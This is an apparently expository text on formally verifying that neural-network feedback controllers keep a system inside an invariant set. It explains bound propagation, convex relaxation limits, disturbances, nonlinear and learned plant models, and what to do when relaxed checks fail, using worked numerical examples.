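Early methods such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) reports that CROWN and DeepPoly achieved better results by dropping this restriction. A common rule sets the lower line's slope α to 1 if u > −l and to 0 otherwise, to minimize the area between the two lines.

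### Backward substitution

CROWN, which Huan Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, combines these lines into a bound on the whole network. It starts at the output and works back to the input. To find an upper bound:

1. Write the quantity of interest as a linear function of the last hidden layer's outputs y.
2. Replace each y by a line in its pre-activation z. Use the upper line if the coefficient of y is positive and the lower line if it is negative.
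3. Replace each z by its weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and collect terms.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only x remains.

The sign rule is needed because multiplying by a negative number reverses an inequality. A lower bound uses the opposite choice of lines.

Suppose the controller in the example had a second hidden layer with one neuron, whose pre-activation is z₃ = y₁ − y₂ + 0.5 and lies between −0.5 and 1.5. Its output y₃ has the upper line 0.75z₃ + 0.375. Substituting for z₃ gives

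y₃ ≤ 0.75y₁ − 0.75y₂ + 0.75.

The bound uses the upper line (1 + x)/2 for y₁, whose coefficient is positive, and the lower line for y₂, whose coefficient is negative. If α = 0, that lower line is 0, so y₃ ≤ 0.375x + 1.125. Over [−1, 1] this bound is at most 1.5, which is the true maximum of y₃.

The lines require pre-activation bounds, which CROWN can also compute by treating each neuron in turn as the output. For the second-layer neuron with pre-activation y₁ + y₂ − 1.5 in the previous section, CROWN sums the same two upper lines that the linear program uses, which again shows that the neuron is always off.

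Once only x remains, the bound has the form a·x + b. Its maximum over a box has a *closed form*, meaning a formula that needs no solver. Each coordinate takes its upper limit if its coefficient is positive and its lower limit if the coefficient is negative. For a box with centre c and half-widths r_j, the maximum is

a·c + b + Σ|a_j|r_j.

Everett and colleagues give similar formulas for other balls. For a Euclidean ball of radius r, the last term becomes r times the Euclidean length of a.

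*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for control engineers, compares the procedure to backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients when training a network. Both make one pass from output to input and take a similar amount of time.

### Folding in the plant

The maximum over the box has to come last, after the plant has entered the calculation. In the example loop, backward substitution gives the control the upper bound

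π(x) ≤ 1.1 − (1.1 + 2.2α)x,

where α is the lower slope of the first neuron. Maximising this over [−1, 1] gives 2.2 + 2.2α, which is at least 2.2. Adding the maximum of 2x, which is 2, then gives 4.2 at best. This is the interval result again, even though the bounds on the controller were linear.

The solution is to bound H_i(Ax + Bπ(x)) as one function of x. Everett and colleagues do this for linear plants. They first compute linear upper and lower bounds on each control input. The signs of the entries of H_iB then determine which of the two applies to each input. If the selected bounds are Px + q, the bound for the facet is

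H_i(A + BP)x + H_iBq,

and only now do they maximise over x. The plant's term H_iAx and the controller's term H_iBPx can cancel, just as they do in the real loop.

Another option is to treat the plant as extra layers after the network and run backward substitution from the facet itself. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett, 2025) applies CROWN to the whole closed loop in this way. *DRIP* (2022) does the same for backward reachability, where earlier CROWN-based methods relaxed only the controller.

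The two approaches can differ when there are several control inputs. Suppose two inputs both equal the output y of the same unstable neuron, and a row of H depends on their difference, which is always zero. Substituting from the facet gives y the coefficient 1 − 1 = 0, so the bound is exact. Bounding the inputs separately gives the upper line minus the lower line, which is positive over most of the range.

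Actuator limits make the relaxed check looser. Two extra ReLU layers can clip the control, as in the exact check, but Everett and colleagues point out that these ReLUs must also be relaxed. They recommend setting α = 0 for these layers. With a positive α, the lower line falls below zero for negative pre-activations, and the bounds can then include control inputs beyond the limits.

### The false failure

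With the plant folded in, the right-hand facet of the example loop becomes

2x − 2.2y₁ + 2.2y₂ ≤ 2x − 2.2αx + 1.1(1 − x) = (0.9 − 2.2α)x + 1.1.

The first neuron has a negative coefficient, so the upper bound uses its lower line αx. The second has a positive coefficient, so the bound uses its upper line (1 − x)/2. The maximum of the resulting linear bound over [−1, 1] is 1.1 + |0.9 − 2.2α|.

| α | Linear bound | Maximum over [−1, 1] |
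|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9x + 1.1 | 2.0 |
| 9/22 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 1/2 | −0.2x + 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 1 | −1.3x + 1.1 | 2.4 |

Every value exceeds the limit of 1, so the check rejects the set even though it is forward-invariant. The left-hand facet gives the same values by symmetry. At α = 1/2, the bound has the same slope as the real loop, −0.2, but its constant term is 1.1. This constant comes from the second neuron's upper line, which allows an output of 0.5 at x = 0, where the real output is 0.

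Shrinking the candidate set doesn't help. On the interval [−s, s], the best bound is 1.1s and the limit is s, so the check fails for every positive s. Changing the gain can help. If k replaces 2.2 in the controller, the loop is x⁺ = (2 − k)x, and [−1, 1] is invariant for every k from 1 to 3. With the best α, the relaxed bound on this interval is 2 − k for k between 1 and 4/3, and k/2 for k between 4/3 and 3. The check therefore passes for gains from 1 to 2 and wrongly fails for gains above 2 and up to 3. At k = 2 the controller sends every state to 0 in one step, but the relaxed bound is 1, which leaves no margin.

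The outcome also depends on how the network represents its function, so two controllers with the same behaviour can get different bounds. Since max(0, −x) = max(0, x) − x, one could rewrite the controller in the example as −2.2x, without any neurons. Bound propagation would then return exactly 0.2.

Chaudhury and colleagues observed something similar in trained controllers. Their plant is a unicycle, a vehicle with two position coordinates and a heading, and they also use linear bounds for the sine and cosine of the heading. They trained two controllers with different weights on a penalty for the volume of the boxes that CROWN computes. Simulated trajectories were almost identical, but the controller trained with the larger weight had much tighter boxes.

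In another experiment they penalised changes in the box from one time step to the next. A single CROWN step from the 22nd box then gave a box that lay inside it, which proves that the 22nd box is forward-invariant. The 22nd box extends from 8.417 to 13.911 in one position coordinate and from −0.553 to 0.458 in the other. They report that without this penalty, simulations commonly suggest that an invariant set exists near the goal, but the bounds are too loose to prove it, which is a false failure if the set really is invariant.

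### Linear programs and optimised slopes

A linear program over the triangles can use all three sides of each triangle at once, so it gives the best bound that the triangles allow. This linear program is the root relaxation of the exact check with tight big-M constants. In the example loop, it reached 1.1 at x = 0, and the linear bound with slope α = 9/22 gives the same value.

*α-CROWN* treats each slope α as an adjustable parameter and improves the bound by gradient descent, without solving a linear program. In the example, the bound is 2.0 at α = 0 and falls at a rate of 2.2 per unit of α until it reaches 1.1 at α = 9/22. Every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time without risking a false pass. *Closing the Loop* describes the resulting bounds as competitive with those of linear programs.

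Each facet can have its own slopes. In the example, the right-hand facet depends only on the first neuron's lower slope, and the left-hand facet only on the second neuron's. In deeper networks, the slopes also affect the pre-activation bounds of later layers, and tighter bounds make the triangles in those layers smaller.

The main reason to avoid linear programs is hardware. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) notes that linear programming solvers typically run on CPUs, while bound propagation runs on GPUs and can handle thousands of subproblems in parallel. Moving each subproblem to a separate solver would slow the whole check down.

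Their method also uses failed checks to look for counterexamples. The closed form for a box identifies the corner where the linear bound is largest, and running that state through the real network shows whether it is a counterexample. In the example with α = 0, the corner is x = 1. Its real successor is −0.2, which doesn't violate the limit, so the check remains undecided.

### The single-neuron barrier

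Better slopes can't bring the example's bound below 1.1, because 1.1 is the linear program's value and no bound that follows from the two triangles can be lower. In 2019, Salman and colleagues showed that this limit applies to every verifier that replaces each layer's activation functions with a convex relaxation of that layer alone. For ReLUs, the tightest such relaxation is the triangle.

Some verifiers in this family work with the *dual* problem, which moves the constraints into the objective, each with an adjustable multiplier. Salman and colleagues prove that the dual of the original problem, with its exact ReLUs, gives the same best bound as the dual of the relaxed problem. They call this common limit the *convex relaxation barrier*.

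They then used more than 22 CPU-years of computation to measure how much existing methods could improve on image classifiers before reaching the barrier. For each image, the largest disturbance that the best relaxation could certify as harmless was only slightly larger than the one certified by an existing fast method. The smallest disturbance that an attack found to change the classification was still 1.5 to 5 times as large as the one the fast method certified. Part of this gap may be due to the attack, which may not find the smallest harmful disturbance. But comparisons with exact mixed-integer results also showed that the best relaxation did little to close the gap. These figures come from image classifiers, so they don't predict how often an invariance check will fail.

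### Beyond single neurons

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) gets past the barrier with cuts like those in the previous section, which use the limits on each of a neuron's inputs. The paper proves that these cuts, together with y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and the input limits, describe the smallest convex set containing the neuron's graph over a box of inputs. For suitable weights, the improvement over the triangle grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

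A neuron with ten inputs can have up to 1,260 such upper inequalities, but finding the one that a given point violates most takes time linear in the number of inputs. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues build two algorithms on this. One uses linear programming, and the other uses bound propagation with linear upper bounds taken from the new inequalities. On image classifiers, the propagation algorithm verified more cases than the best possible method based on triangles.

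Their relaxation still treats each neuron separately, so the bound for the example loop stays at 1.1. *Multi-neuron relaxations* enclose the joint graph of several neurons. For the two neurons in the example, the points (x, y₁, y₂) form two line segments, from (−1, 0, 1) to the origin and from the origin to (1, 1, 0). The smallest convex set containing both is a triangle in the plane y₁ − y₂ = x, so the joint relaxation includes the equation that removed the false root bound in the exact check.

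Bound propagation can use such an equation by means of a multiplier. Since y₁ − y₂ − x is zero for every real state, adding any multiple of it to the objective doesn't change the true maximum. With a multiplier of 2.2, the objective becomes

2x − 2.2y₁ + 2.2y₂ + 2.2(y₁ − y₂ − x) = −0.2x.

Both neurons disappear, and the bound is exactly 0.2. Cutting planes, which are usually inequalities, work the same way. If g ≥ 0 holds for all real states, we add λg to the objective, with λ ≥ 0. This never lowers the objective at real states, so an upper bound on the new objective is also an upper bound on the old one at those states. *Closing the Loop* describes this technique in β-CROWN, which uses it for the constraints from splitting a neuron into its on and off cases, and optimises the multipliers together with the slopes.

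Choosing which neurons to combine is hard because a hundred unstable neurons form 4,950 pairs, most of which may add little. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues found that their single-neuron method was competitive with kPoly, a verifier that relaxes groups of neurons jointly, and certified more images in several cases.

### Polytopes and tools that take boxes

The closed form works for boxes, but a candidate set Hx ≤ h is often another kind of polytope. The simplest workaround is to enclose the set in a box and bound the successor over the whole box. This is sound, but it also requires states in the box that are outside the candidate set to land inside the set.

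For the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1 and the closed loop f(x) = 0.6x, which has no neurons, the true maximum of x₁ + x₂ after one step is 0.6, so the facet x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 holds. The smallest box enclosing the diamond also contains the corner (1, 1), which lies outside the diamond and has successor (0.6, 0.6). The bound over the box is therefore 1.2, which exceeds 1, so the relaxed check fails on this facet.

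Everett and colleagues avoid this by using a linear program to maximise the final linear function over the polytope itself. The program's only unknowns are the state variables, so it is much smaller than one over all the triangles. In the diamond example it gives 0.6. The pre-activation bounds still come from the enclosing box, so the relaxation is valid but looser than necessary.

Multipliers can achieve the same result without a solver. Each quantity h_j − H_jx is nonnegative on the candidate set, so one can add a nonnegative multiple of it to the objective and then use the closed form for the enclosing box. For the diamond, adding 0.6(1 − x₁ − x₂) to 0.6x₁ + 0.6x₂ gives the constant 0.6. The best multipliers always give the same value as the linear program.

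If the candidate set is a zonotope c + Gξ, such as a parallelogram, a change of variables turns it into a box. Making the map ξ ↦ c + Gξ the first layer of the closed loop, with ξ as the input, loses no precision.

For a general polytope, one can also rewrite the condition to cover every state in a box enclosing the candidate set. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues recommends this because the verifier accepts only boxes as input domains. The rewritten condition requires every x in the box either to lie outside the candidate set or to satisfy H_i f(x) ≤ h_i. The verifier certifies a box if it can prove one of these alternatives for the whole box. The original box contains states both inside and outside the set, so the rewriting has little effect until the verifier splits the box into smaller ones and can discard those that lie entirely outside the set.

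## Plants that are not linear, and disturbances

So far the plant has been linear and each state has had exactly one successor. Many real plants satisfy neither assumption. Wind disturbs an aircraft's motion, a pendulum's acceleration depends on the sine of its angle, and sometimes the only available model of a plant is another neural network. The facet test still works in these cases if the program or the linear bounds include every successor the real plant could produce.

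### Bounded disturbances

Suppose the successor is f(x) + d, where the disturbance d can take any value in a known bounded set D. A set is *robustly positively invariant* if every state in it has all its possible successors in it. The facet test must then hold for the worst disturbance, so it maximises over x and d together. Because d is simply added, the maximum splits into two parts, and row i passes if

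max H_i f(x) over x in S + max H_i d over d in D ≤ h_i.

The first part is the facet test without a disturbance. If coordinate j of d has magnitude at most r_j, the second part is Σ_j |H_ij| r_j. The disturbance therefore adds no binary variables to the exact check and only a constant to the relaxed one.

In the example loop, a disturbance of at most 0.05 raises the maximum from 0.2 to 0.25 on both facets. The interval remains invariant for any disturbance up to the margin of 0.8.

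The disturbance d must have a hard bound. If d follows a normal distribution, no bounded set is robustly invariant, because d can be arbitrarily large. An engineer can truncate the distribution at a chosen size, but the guarantee no longer holds if a larger disturbance occurs.

The sum also splits only if the disturbance acts after the controller has chosen its input. A sensor error e changes what the controller receives, so the example loop becomes

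x⁺ = 2x + π(x + e) = −0.2x − 2.2e.

An error of 0.05 now raises the maximum to 0.31, and the loop tolerates errors up to about 0.36 instead of 0.8. In a larger network, e becomes an extra variable in the program, and the pre-activation bounds must hold for every possible x + e.

### Piecewise affine plants

A *piecewise affine plant* follows a different affine rule in each region. A walking robot, for example, moves differently depending on whether its foot touches the ground. Let region i be the set of states x and inputs v with G_i(x, v) ≤ g_i, and let its rule be x⁺ = A_i x + B_i v + p_i + d.

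Teichrib and Schulze Darup encode such plants with a technique that Bemporad and Morari published in 1999. Each region gets a binary variable γ_i and its own copy q_i of the successor. The constraints are:

- Σγ_i = 1
- G_i(x, v) ≤ g_i + M(1 − γ_i)
- −M(1 − γ_i) ≤ A_i x + B_i v + p_i + d − q_i ≤ M(1 − γ_i)
- −Mγ_i ≤ q_i ≤ Mγ_i
- x⁺ = Σq_i

The first constraint selects exactly one region. For that region γ_i = 1, so the second constraint places the state and input inside it, and the third sets q_i equal to the successor under that region's rule. For every other region γ_i = 0, so the fourth constraint sets q_i to zero, and the big-M constant M makes the second and third non-binding. The sum in the last line therefore equals the successor from the selected region.

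The disturbance can have different limits in different regions. If the limit in region i is E_i d ≤ e_i, the encoding includes the constraint E_i d ≤ e_i + M(1 − γ_i), which restricts d only when that region is active.

Teichrib and Schulze Darup use *maxout* networks, in which each neuron outputs the largest of several affine functions, called channels. A ReLU neuron is the special case with two channels, z and 0. The encoding requires the output to be at least as large as every channel, and one binary variable per channel selects the channel that the output equals. The program for each facet has one binary variable per region and one per neuron channel. As with a linear plant, solving one program per facet decides invariance exactly.

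### A certified box for a switching plant

Their first case study has two state variables, each between −10 and 10, and one input between −1 and 1. The plant has four regions, one for each quadrant of the plane, and its rules give different successors where the quadrants meet. At the state (5, 0), the rule for the upper quadrant gives (−0.2, −0.695) and the rule for the lower one gives (4.68, 3.94), before the input is added to the first coordinate. A small disturbance that pushes the state across the axis can therefore change the next state by several units. Some simulated trajectories departed sharply from the undisturbed one in this way. The check covers these jumps because the program allows any disturbance and any region that contains the state.

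The controller has three layers of three neurons with three channels each. It was trained on data from 1,000 random states to imitate a model predictive controller that ignores disturbances. Each facet program has 31 binary variables, 4 for the regions and 27 for the channels. Exactly one region and one channel per neuron can be active, so there are 4 × 3⁹ = 78,732 possible combinations.

The method also computes the candidate set. It starts from the set of all allowed states and computes the four facet maxima, which give the smallest box containing every successor. The intersection of this box with the set of allowed states becomes the next candidate, and the process repeats until every successor of the candidate is inside it. With a disturbance of up to 0.15 in each coordinate, this takes one iteration and certifies the box [−7.3, 8.91] × [−10, 8.52].

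Teichrib and Schulze Darup (2024), in *Reachability analysis for piecewise affine systems with neural network-based controllers*, had already analysed the same plant without a disturbance and obtained [−7.15, 8.76] × [−10, 8.37], which is smaller by 0.15 on three sides than the set certified with the disturbance. The disturbance enlarges the certified set because the procedure returns a box around the successors of all allowed states, and a disturbance spreads those successors out. The fourth side doesn't move because the state limit cuts it off at −10.

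The matching differences suggest that both papers use the same network. If they do, the larger box is also invariant without a disturbance, since d = 0 is an allowed value, so the 2024 box was not the largest invariant one. The 2024 paper describes its box only as an inner approximation and shows a trajectory that starts outside the box and never violates the constraints. The size of a box certified in this way is therefore a poor measure of the controller's robustness.

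With the disturbance, Teichrib and Schulze Darup also show that every trajectory from the certified box enters a small set around the origin within 51 steps and stays there. At each of the 51 steps, they enclose the successors in a polytope with eight facet directions and use that polytope as the next starting set. This takes 408 programs with 31 binary variables each. Encoding all 51 steps at once would take eight programs, but each would have 1,581 binary variables.

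They also prove that the small set is stable, meaning that trajectories starting near it stay near it. This proof requires the sets to shrink by a factor greater than 1 in the last step. They report a factor of 1 + 9 × 10⁻⁷, which is close enough to 1 for rounding in the solver to matter. The invariance of the large box doesn't depend on this factor.

### Approximation error as a disturbance

A nonlinear plant can often be approximated by a piecewise affine one. Teichrib and Schulze Darup do this in their second case study, for a double integrator with an added quadratic term:

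x⁺ = (x₁ + x₂ + 0.5v, x₂ + v) + 0.025(x₁² + x₂²)·(1, 1).

Both states lie between −6 and 6, and the input lies between −2 and 2. The state space is divided into nine squares with sides of length 4, and an affine rule is fitted to each by least squares. The largest error in either coordinate is 0.1186. This error is treated as a disturbance d, which can take any value up to 0.1186 in each coordinate.

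Every successor of the real plant equals the approximate successor plus the approximation error, which is one of the allowed disturbances. So if the piecewise affine plant keeps the state in the set under all these disturbances, the real plant does too. The controller here has five layers of five neurons with five channels each, so each program has 9 + 125 = 134 binary variables. The search for a robustly invariant set takes 19 iterations, again with eight facet directions.

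The check is now sufficient for invariance but no longer necessary, because the program may combine any state with any error up to the limit, whereas the real error has only one value at each state. Suppose the plant in the example loop gains a cubic term and becomes x⁺ = 2x + x³ + π(x). The closed loop is −0.2x + x³, whose maximum over [−1, 1] is 0.8, at x = 1, so the interval is invariant. If we treat the cubic term as a disturbance of up to 1, the maximum becomes 0.2 + 1 = 1.2, and the check fails. The program has combined the state x = −1 with an error of +1, which occurs only at x = 1.

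A better approximation can avoid the false failure. On [−1, 1], x³ differs from 0.75x by at most 0.25. The approximate closed loop is then 0.55x, and the check gives 0.55 + 0.25 = 0.8, which is the true maximum.

Using more regions also reduces the error, but it adds binary variables. Within one square of the double integrator, the quadratic term differs from an affine function by 0.025(t₁² + t₂²), where t₁ and t₂ are distances from the centre. This difference ranges from 0 to 0.2, so even the best affine rule has a maximum error of 0.1. Least squares leaves a slightly larger maximum error because it minimises the average squared error. Halving the sides of the squares would reduce the smallest possible maximum error to 0.025 but require 36 regions.

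The error limit must be valid throughout the candidate set, because a limit that is too small can cause a false pass. Teichrib and Schulze Darup require it to hold for every allowed combination of state and input, but for invariance alone it only has to hold at the inputs the controller chooses.

### Enclosing a nonlinear function

A single error limit is looser than necessary where the approximation is good. One can instead bound the function from above and below by piecewise linear functions that follow its shape. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) does this in two steps.

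First, they split the dynamics into functions of one variable by introducing auxiliary variables. For example, sin(x² + y − log z) becomes

v₁ = x², v₂ = log z, v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂, v₄ = sin v₃.

Products are harder because they involve two variables. OVERT rescales both variables to make them positive, then rewrites xy as exp(log x + log y).

Second, they replace each nonlinear equation with a lower and an upper bound. Where a function is *concave* (curves downwards), a *secant* (a line joining two points on the graph) lies below the graph between those points, and every tangent lies above it. Where the function is convex, the secant lies above the graph and the tangents lie below. OVERT therefore splits each function at the points where its curvature changes sign, and places the breakpoints to minimize the area between each bound and the function.

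The function sin x is concave on [0, π/2], and two line segments can bound it on each side. For the lower bound, the best breakpoint is where the slope of the curve equals that of the secant across the whole interval. This gives cos x = 2/π, or x ≈ 0.881, where the sine is 0.771. The lower bound runs from (0, 0) to (0.881, 0.771) and on to (1.571, 1). For the upper bound, OVERT uses the tangents at both ends, y = x and y = 1, which meet at x = 1.

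| x | Lower bound | sin x | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.479 | 0.5 |
| 0.881 | 0.771 | 0.771 | 0.881 |
| 1 | 0.811 | 0.841 | 1 |
| 1.571 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The upper bound needs no binary variable because it consists of two inequalities that hold everywhere, v ≤ x and v ≤ 1. The lower bound needs one because v only has to be at least the smaller of 0.876x and 0.479 + 0.332x. OVERT writes both bounds using max and min operations, which can be encoded like ReLUs. It also moves each bound slightly away from the function, by 0.01 in the pendulum example of Sidrane and colleagues, so rounding errors don't make the bound invalid.

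To see the effect on an invariance check, replace 2x in the example loop with 2 sin x, so that x⁺ = 2 sin x + π(x). The sine is convex on [−1, 0], where a single secant gives the upper bound 0.841x. On [0, 1], the tangent at zero gives the upper bound x. The exact encoding reproduces the control −2.2x, so the right-hand facet has two cases:

- For x ≤ 0, the bound is 2 × 0.841x − 2.2x = −0.517x, which is at most 0.517.
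- For x ≥ 0, the bound is 2x − 2.2x = −0.2x, which is at most 0.

The check returns 0.517. This is the true maximum because the secant touches the curve at the worst state, x = −1. The left-hand facet gives the same value by symmetry. Moving the bounds by 0.01 would raise the result to 0.537, still well below the limit of 1.

The enclosure can make the computed maximum too high, so the solver may report a *spurious counterexample*, a state that leaves the set under the enclosure but not under the real plant. Simulating the real plant for one step from that state shows whether the counterexample is spurious. More segments make the enclosure tighter but add binary variables. If every facet has a positive margin, a sufficiently fine enclosure will pass in principle, because the network's encoding is exact and the error from enclosing the plant can be made as small as necessary.

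### Functions of several variables

Splitting a function into one-variable pieces produces many constraints. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, instead bound each component of the dynamics directly as a function of several variables. For a function of two variables, they place a grid over its domain and give each grid point a lower and an upper value. They divide each grid cell into two triangles and interpolate the values linearly across each, which gives a lower and an upper surface. The *polyhedral enclosure* is the region between these surfaces, and it must contain the function whichever diagonal is used to divide each cell.

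For example, x₂ cos x₁ lies between −5 and 5 when both variables do. If the only grid points are the four corners, with the values −5 and 5 at each, the enclosure is a cube. This is valid but very loose. With more grid points, the surfaces can follow the function.

Akinwande and colleagues build tighter enclosures from OVERT's one-variable bounds. They extend each bound to the full set of variables, add grid points by interpolation until the bounds share a grid, and combine the values at each point. For a sum, they add the two lower values and the two upper values. For a difference f − g, the new lower value is the lower value of f minus the upper value of g. Checking the grid points is enough for sums and differences because all the surfaces are flat on each triangle, but it isn't enough for products. For example, xy is zero at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.25 halfway between the last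 two, so an enclosure of a product needs extra room between the grid points.

The enclosure then becomes part of a mixed-integer program. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) note in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* that standard techniques give a program whose solutions are exactly the points of the enclosure. One such technique uses a binary variable for each triangle to select the triangle that contains the state. The state and the two bounds are then weighted averages of their values at that triangle's corners.

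The grid grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten points per axis give 100 grid points and 162 triangles for a function of two variables, but 10,000 grid points for a function of four. The method therefore suits plants in which each nonlinear term involves few variables. The main example in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, a unicycle model of a car, has four state variables, but its nonlinear terms, x₄ cos x₃ and x₄ sin x₃, each depend on only two.

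OVERT, polyhedral enclosures and the verifier in *Closing the Loop*, which also uses polyhedral enclosures, were designed to track a system over a fixed number of steps. To check invariance, one can use the candidate set as the starting set and analyse a single step. But the candidate set is usually much larger than the starting sets in reachability studies. In the unicycle example, the initial heading varies by only 0.01 radians, and a single secant approximates the cosine over that range to within about 0.00001. If the headings in a candidate set covered one radian, the same accuracy would require about a hundred segments.

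The disturbance in the unicycle example is also very small. It changes the acceleration by at most 0.0001, so over a time step of 0.2 it changes the velocity by at most 0.00002.

### Linear bounds through the plant's own operations

Bound propagation can handle a nonlinear plant without a solver. Backward substitution starts from the facet as before, but it passes through the plant's operations before it reaches the controller. Each nonlinear operation needs linear upper and lower bounds over the range of its inputs, just as an unstable neuron does. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues lists rules for operations including division, powers, exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions.

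For the sine, the rule depends on the range of its input. If the sine is concave on that range, the lower bound is a secant and the upper bound is a tangent, and if it is convex the two swap. If the range includes both kinds of curvature, both bounds are tangents. On [−1, 1], the tightest upper line that touches the curve at x = −1 also touches it near x = 0.494. By symmetry, this gives

0.881x − 0.039 ≤ sin x ≤ 0.881x + 0.039.

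For the loop x⁺ = 2 sin x + π(x), combining the upper line with the relaxed neurons gives the bound

(0.661 − 2.2α)x + 1.178.

With the best slope, α ≈ 0.3, the maximum is 1.178, so the check wrongly rejects the interval. The relaxed neurons cause this error. If we replace them with the exact control −2.2x and keep the line for the sine, the maximum is 0.517, the true value.

Products need bounds that involve both variables. For x between l_x and u_x and y between l_y and u_y, the tutorial uses *McCormick bounds*. The two upper bounds are

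- xy ≤ l_y x + u_x y − u_x l_y
- xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

and there are two similar lower bounds. Bound propagation can use either upper bound or a weighted average of the two.

These bounds are exact at the corners of the rectangle but can be loose in the middle. When both variables lie between −1 and 1, the bounds allow any value from −1 to 1 at the origin, where the true product is 0. Halving both ranges reduces the largest error to a quarter, so smaller sets help especially with products.

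As with interval arithmetic, the way one writes the plant's equations affects how tight the bounds are. If x² is written as the product of x with itself, the McCormick bounds allow it to equal −1 at x = 0. Writing it as a square avoids this, because α,β-CROWN has a separate rule for squares.

Exact and relaxed methods can also be combined. In their 2024 paper, Teichrib and Schulze Darup suggest replacing their mixed-integer programs with a faster method that uses no binary variables but gives looser bounds. Their results would still hold if each computed set contains all successors of its starting set and shrinking the starting set never adds states to the computed set. A single invariance check needs only the first condition.

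### Plants learned from data

When no equations are available for the plant, engineers can train a neural network to predict the next state from the current state and input. *Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* uses a ReLU network of this kind, whose input is the state and the control stacked into one vector. The exact encoding chains the controller and plant networks, so the plant network takes the state x and the controller's output v and returns x⁺. The program has one binary variable for each unstable neuron in either network, so a controller with 50 unstable neurons and a plant model with 100 give 150 binary variables.

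For bound propagation, the two networks form one longer network, with x feeding into both parts. Many learned models predict the change in the state instead of the next state itself. The α,β-CROWN tutorial gives an example with one state variable,

x⁺ = x + 0.1·N(x),

where N is a network with two hidden layers of 16 neurons and x lies between −1 and 1. As with an expanding plant, interval propagation can't certify this interval unless its range for N has zero width. Backward substitution may succeed, because it keeps the term x.

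Passing the check proves that the candidate set is invariant for the model, but Sidrane and colleagues warn that a proof for a model fitted to data doesn't carry over to the original plant. To extend the proof to the plant, one must bound the difference between the model's prediction and the real successor by some ε, and the check must pass with a disturbance of up to ε. The same applies to approximate equations, such as the pendulum model in *OVERT*, which introduces error by replacing continuous motion with discrete Euler steps.

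Models with short time steps often leave little room for such errors. In the tutorial's example, the successor of x = 1 is 1 + 0.1·N(1). If N(1) = −1, the margin on the right-hand facet is at most 0.1, so the check fails for any ε above 0.1.

Calculus can provide a valid ε for a plant with known equations. For a learned model, test data give the error only at the sampled states, so bounding it between them requires a limit on how quickly the error can change. Suppose the learned model of the plant in the example loop is exactly 2x + v, and tests of the real closed loop at states 0.1 apart show errors of at most 0.1. Every state in the candidate set is within 0.05 of a test. If the error changes by at most 4 per unit of x, it can exceed the error at the nearest test by at most 0.2, which gives ε = 0.3. The facet test returns 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5 and the set passes. But the rate of 4 is an assumption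 about the real plant that the tests alone can't confirm.

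## What to do when the relaxed check fails

A relaxed check can fail because some state in the candidate set leaves it, or because the bound is too loose to show that none does. In the example loop, the bound is loose, at 1.1 when the true maximum is 0.2. For a real network, an engineer knows only the bound. It makes sense to search for a violating state first, because finding one proves that the set is not forward-invariant, and to tighten the bound only if the search finds none.

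### Searching for a real violation

The obvious state to test is the one where the relaxed bound peaks. Simulating the real loop for one step from there shows whether the successor leaves the set. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) describes a verifier that does this for every subproblem, running the real network on the solution of the relaxed linear program.

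In the example loop, the linear program over the triangles reaches its maximum at x = 0. The real successor of 0 is 0, so this state is not a violation, but other states in the set could still be. If the gain were 3.2 instead of 2.2, the relaxed bound would rise to 1.6, and its maximum would still be at x = 0, whose successor would still be 0. But the closed loop would be x⁺ = −1.2x, which sends x = 1 to −1.2, outside the set. The relaxed bound peaks at 0 because the triangles are loosest there, while the real successor is largest in magnitude at the ends of the interval.

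Checking the corners of the set finds this violation immediately. A box with n state variables has 2^n corners, so this is practical for up to about twenty variables, or roughly a million corners. Checking only the corners can miss a violation in the interior, so the search should also include random states.

Gradient ascent is a better way to search for a violation than sampling random states. The α,β-CROWN tutorial by Li and colleagues recommends starting from a large batch of states and moving each one to bring its successor closer to breaking the limit. After each step, the method projects any state that left the allowed set back onto it. With a gain of 3.2, the objective for the right-hand facet is −1.2x, so a state that starts at 0.3 moves left until it reaches −1, whose successor is 1.2.

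Gradient ascent can get stuck at a local maximum. If the plant is linear, one can also fix each neuron as active or inactive, according to its mode at the worst state found so far. The closed loop is then affine, and a linear program finds the worst state in the region where the neurons keep those modes.

The tutorial first runs the gradient search for violations. If the search finds none, the tutorial runs a single pass of bound propagation, and it splits the region only if that pass can't rule out a violation. It then continues the search inside each part, because violations can be easier to find in a smaller region.

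### Finding out where the bound is loose

If the search finds nothing, the next step is to find out why the bound is loose, since different causes need different remedies.

The check may fail because the program ignores the control's dependence on the state. One way to test for this is to replace the network with a linear controller, such as −2.2x, and use a linear plant. Backward substitution over the whole loop should then return the exact maximum, 0.2, because there is nothing to relax. A program that bounds 2x and the control separately returns 4.2 instead. It is better to correct this mistake before splitting, because making up for it by splitting takes a lot of computation.

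The relaxed check can also fail because of the enclosure of a nonlinear plant. Encoding the controller exactly while keeping the enclosure tests for this. In the cubic loop x⁺ = 2x + x³ + π(x), treating x³ as a disturbance gave a maximum of 1.2 even with the exact controller, so better bounds on the neurons could not have certified the interval.

Making the plant linear while keeping the neurons relaxed shows how much of the looseness comes from the ReLU relaxation. For the loop x⁺ = 2 sin x + π(x), replacing 2 sin x with 2x lowers the relaxed bound only from 1.178 to 1.1, so the relaxed neurons cause nearly all of the looseness.

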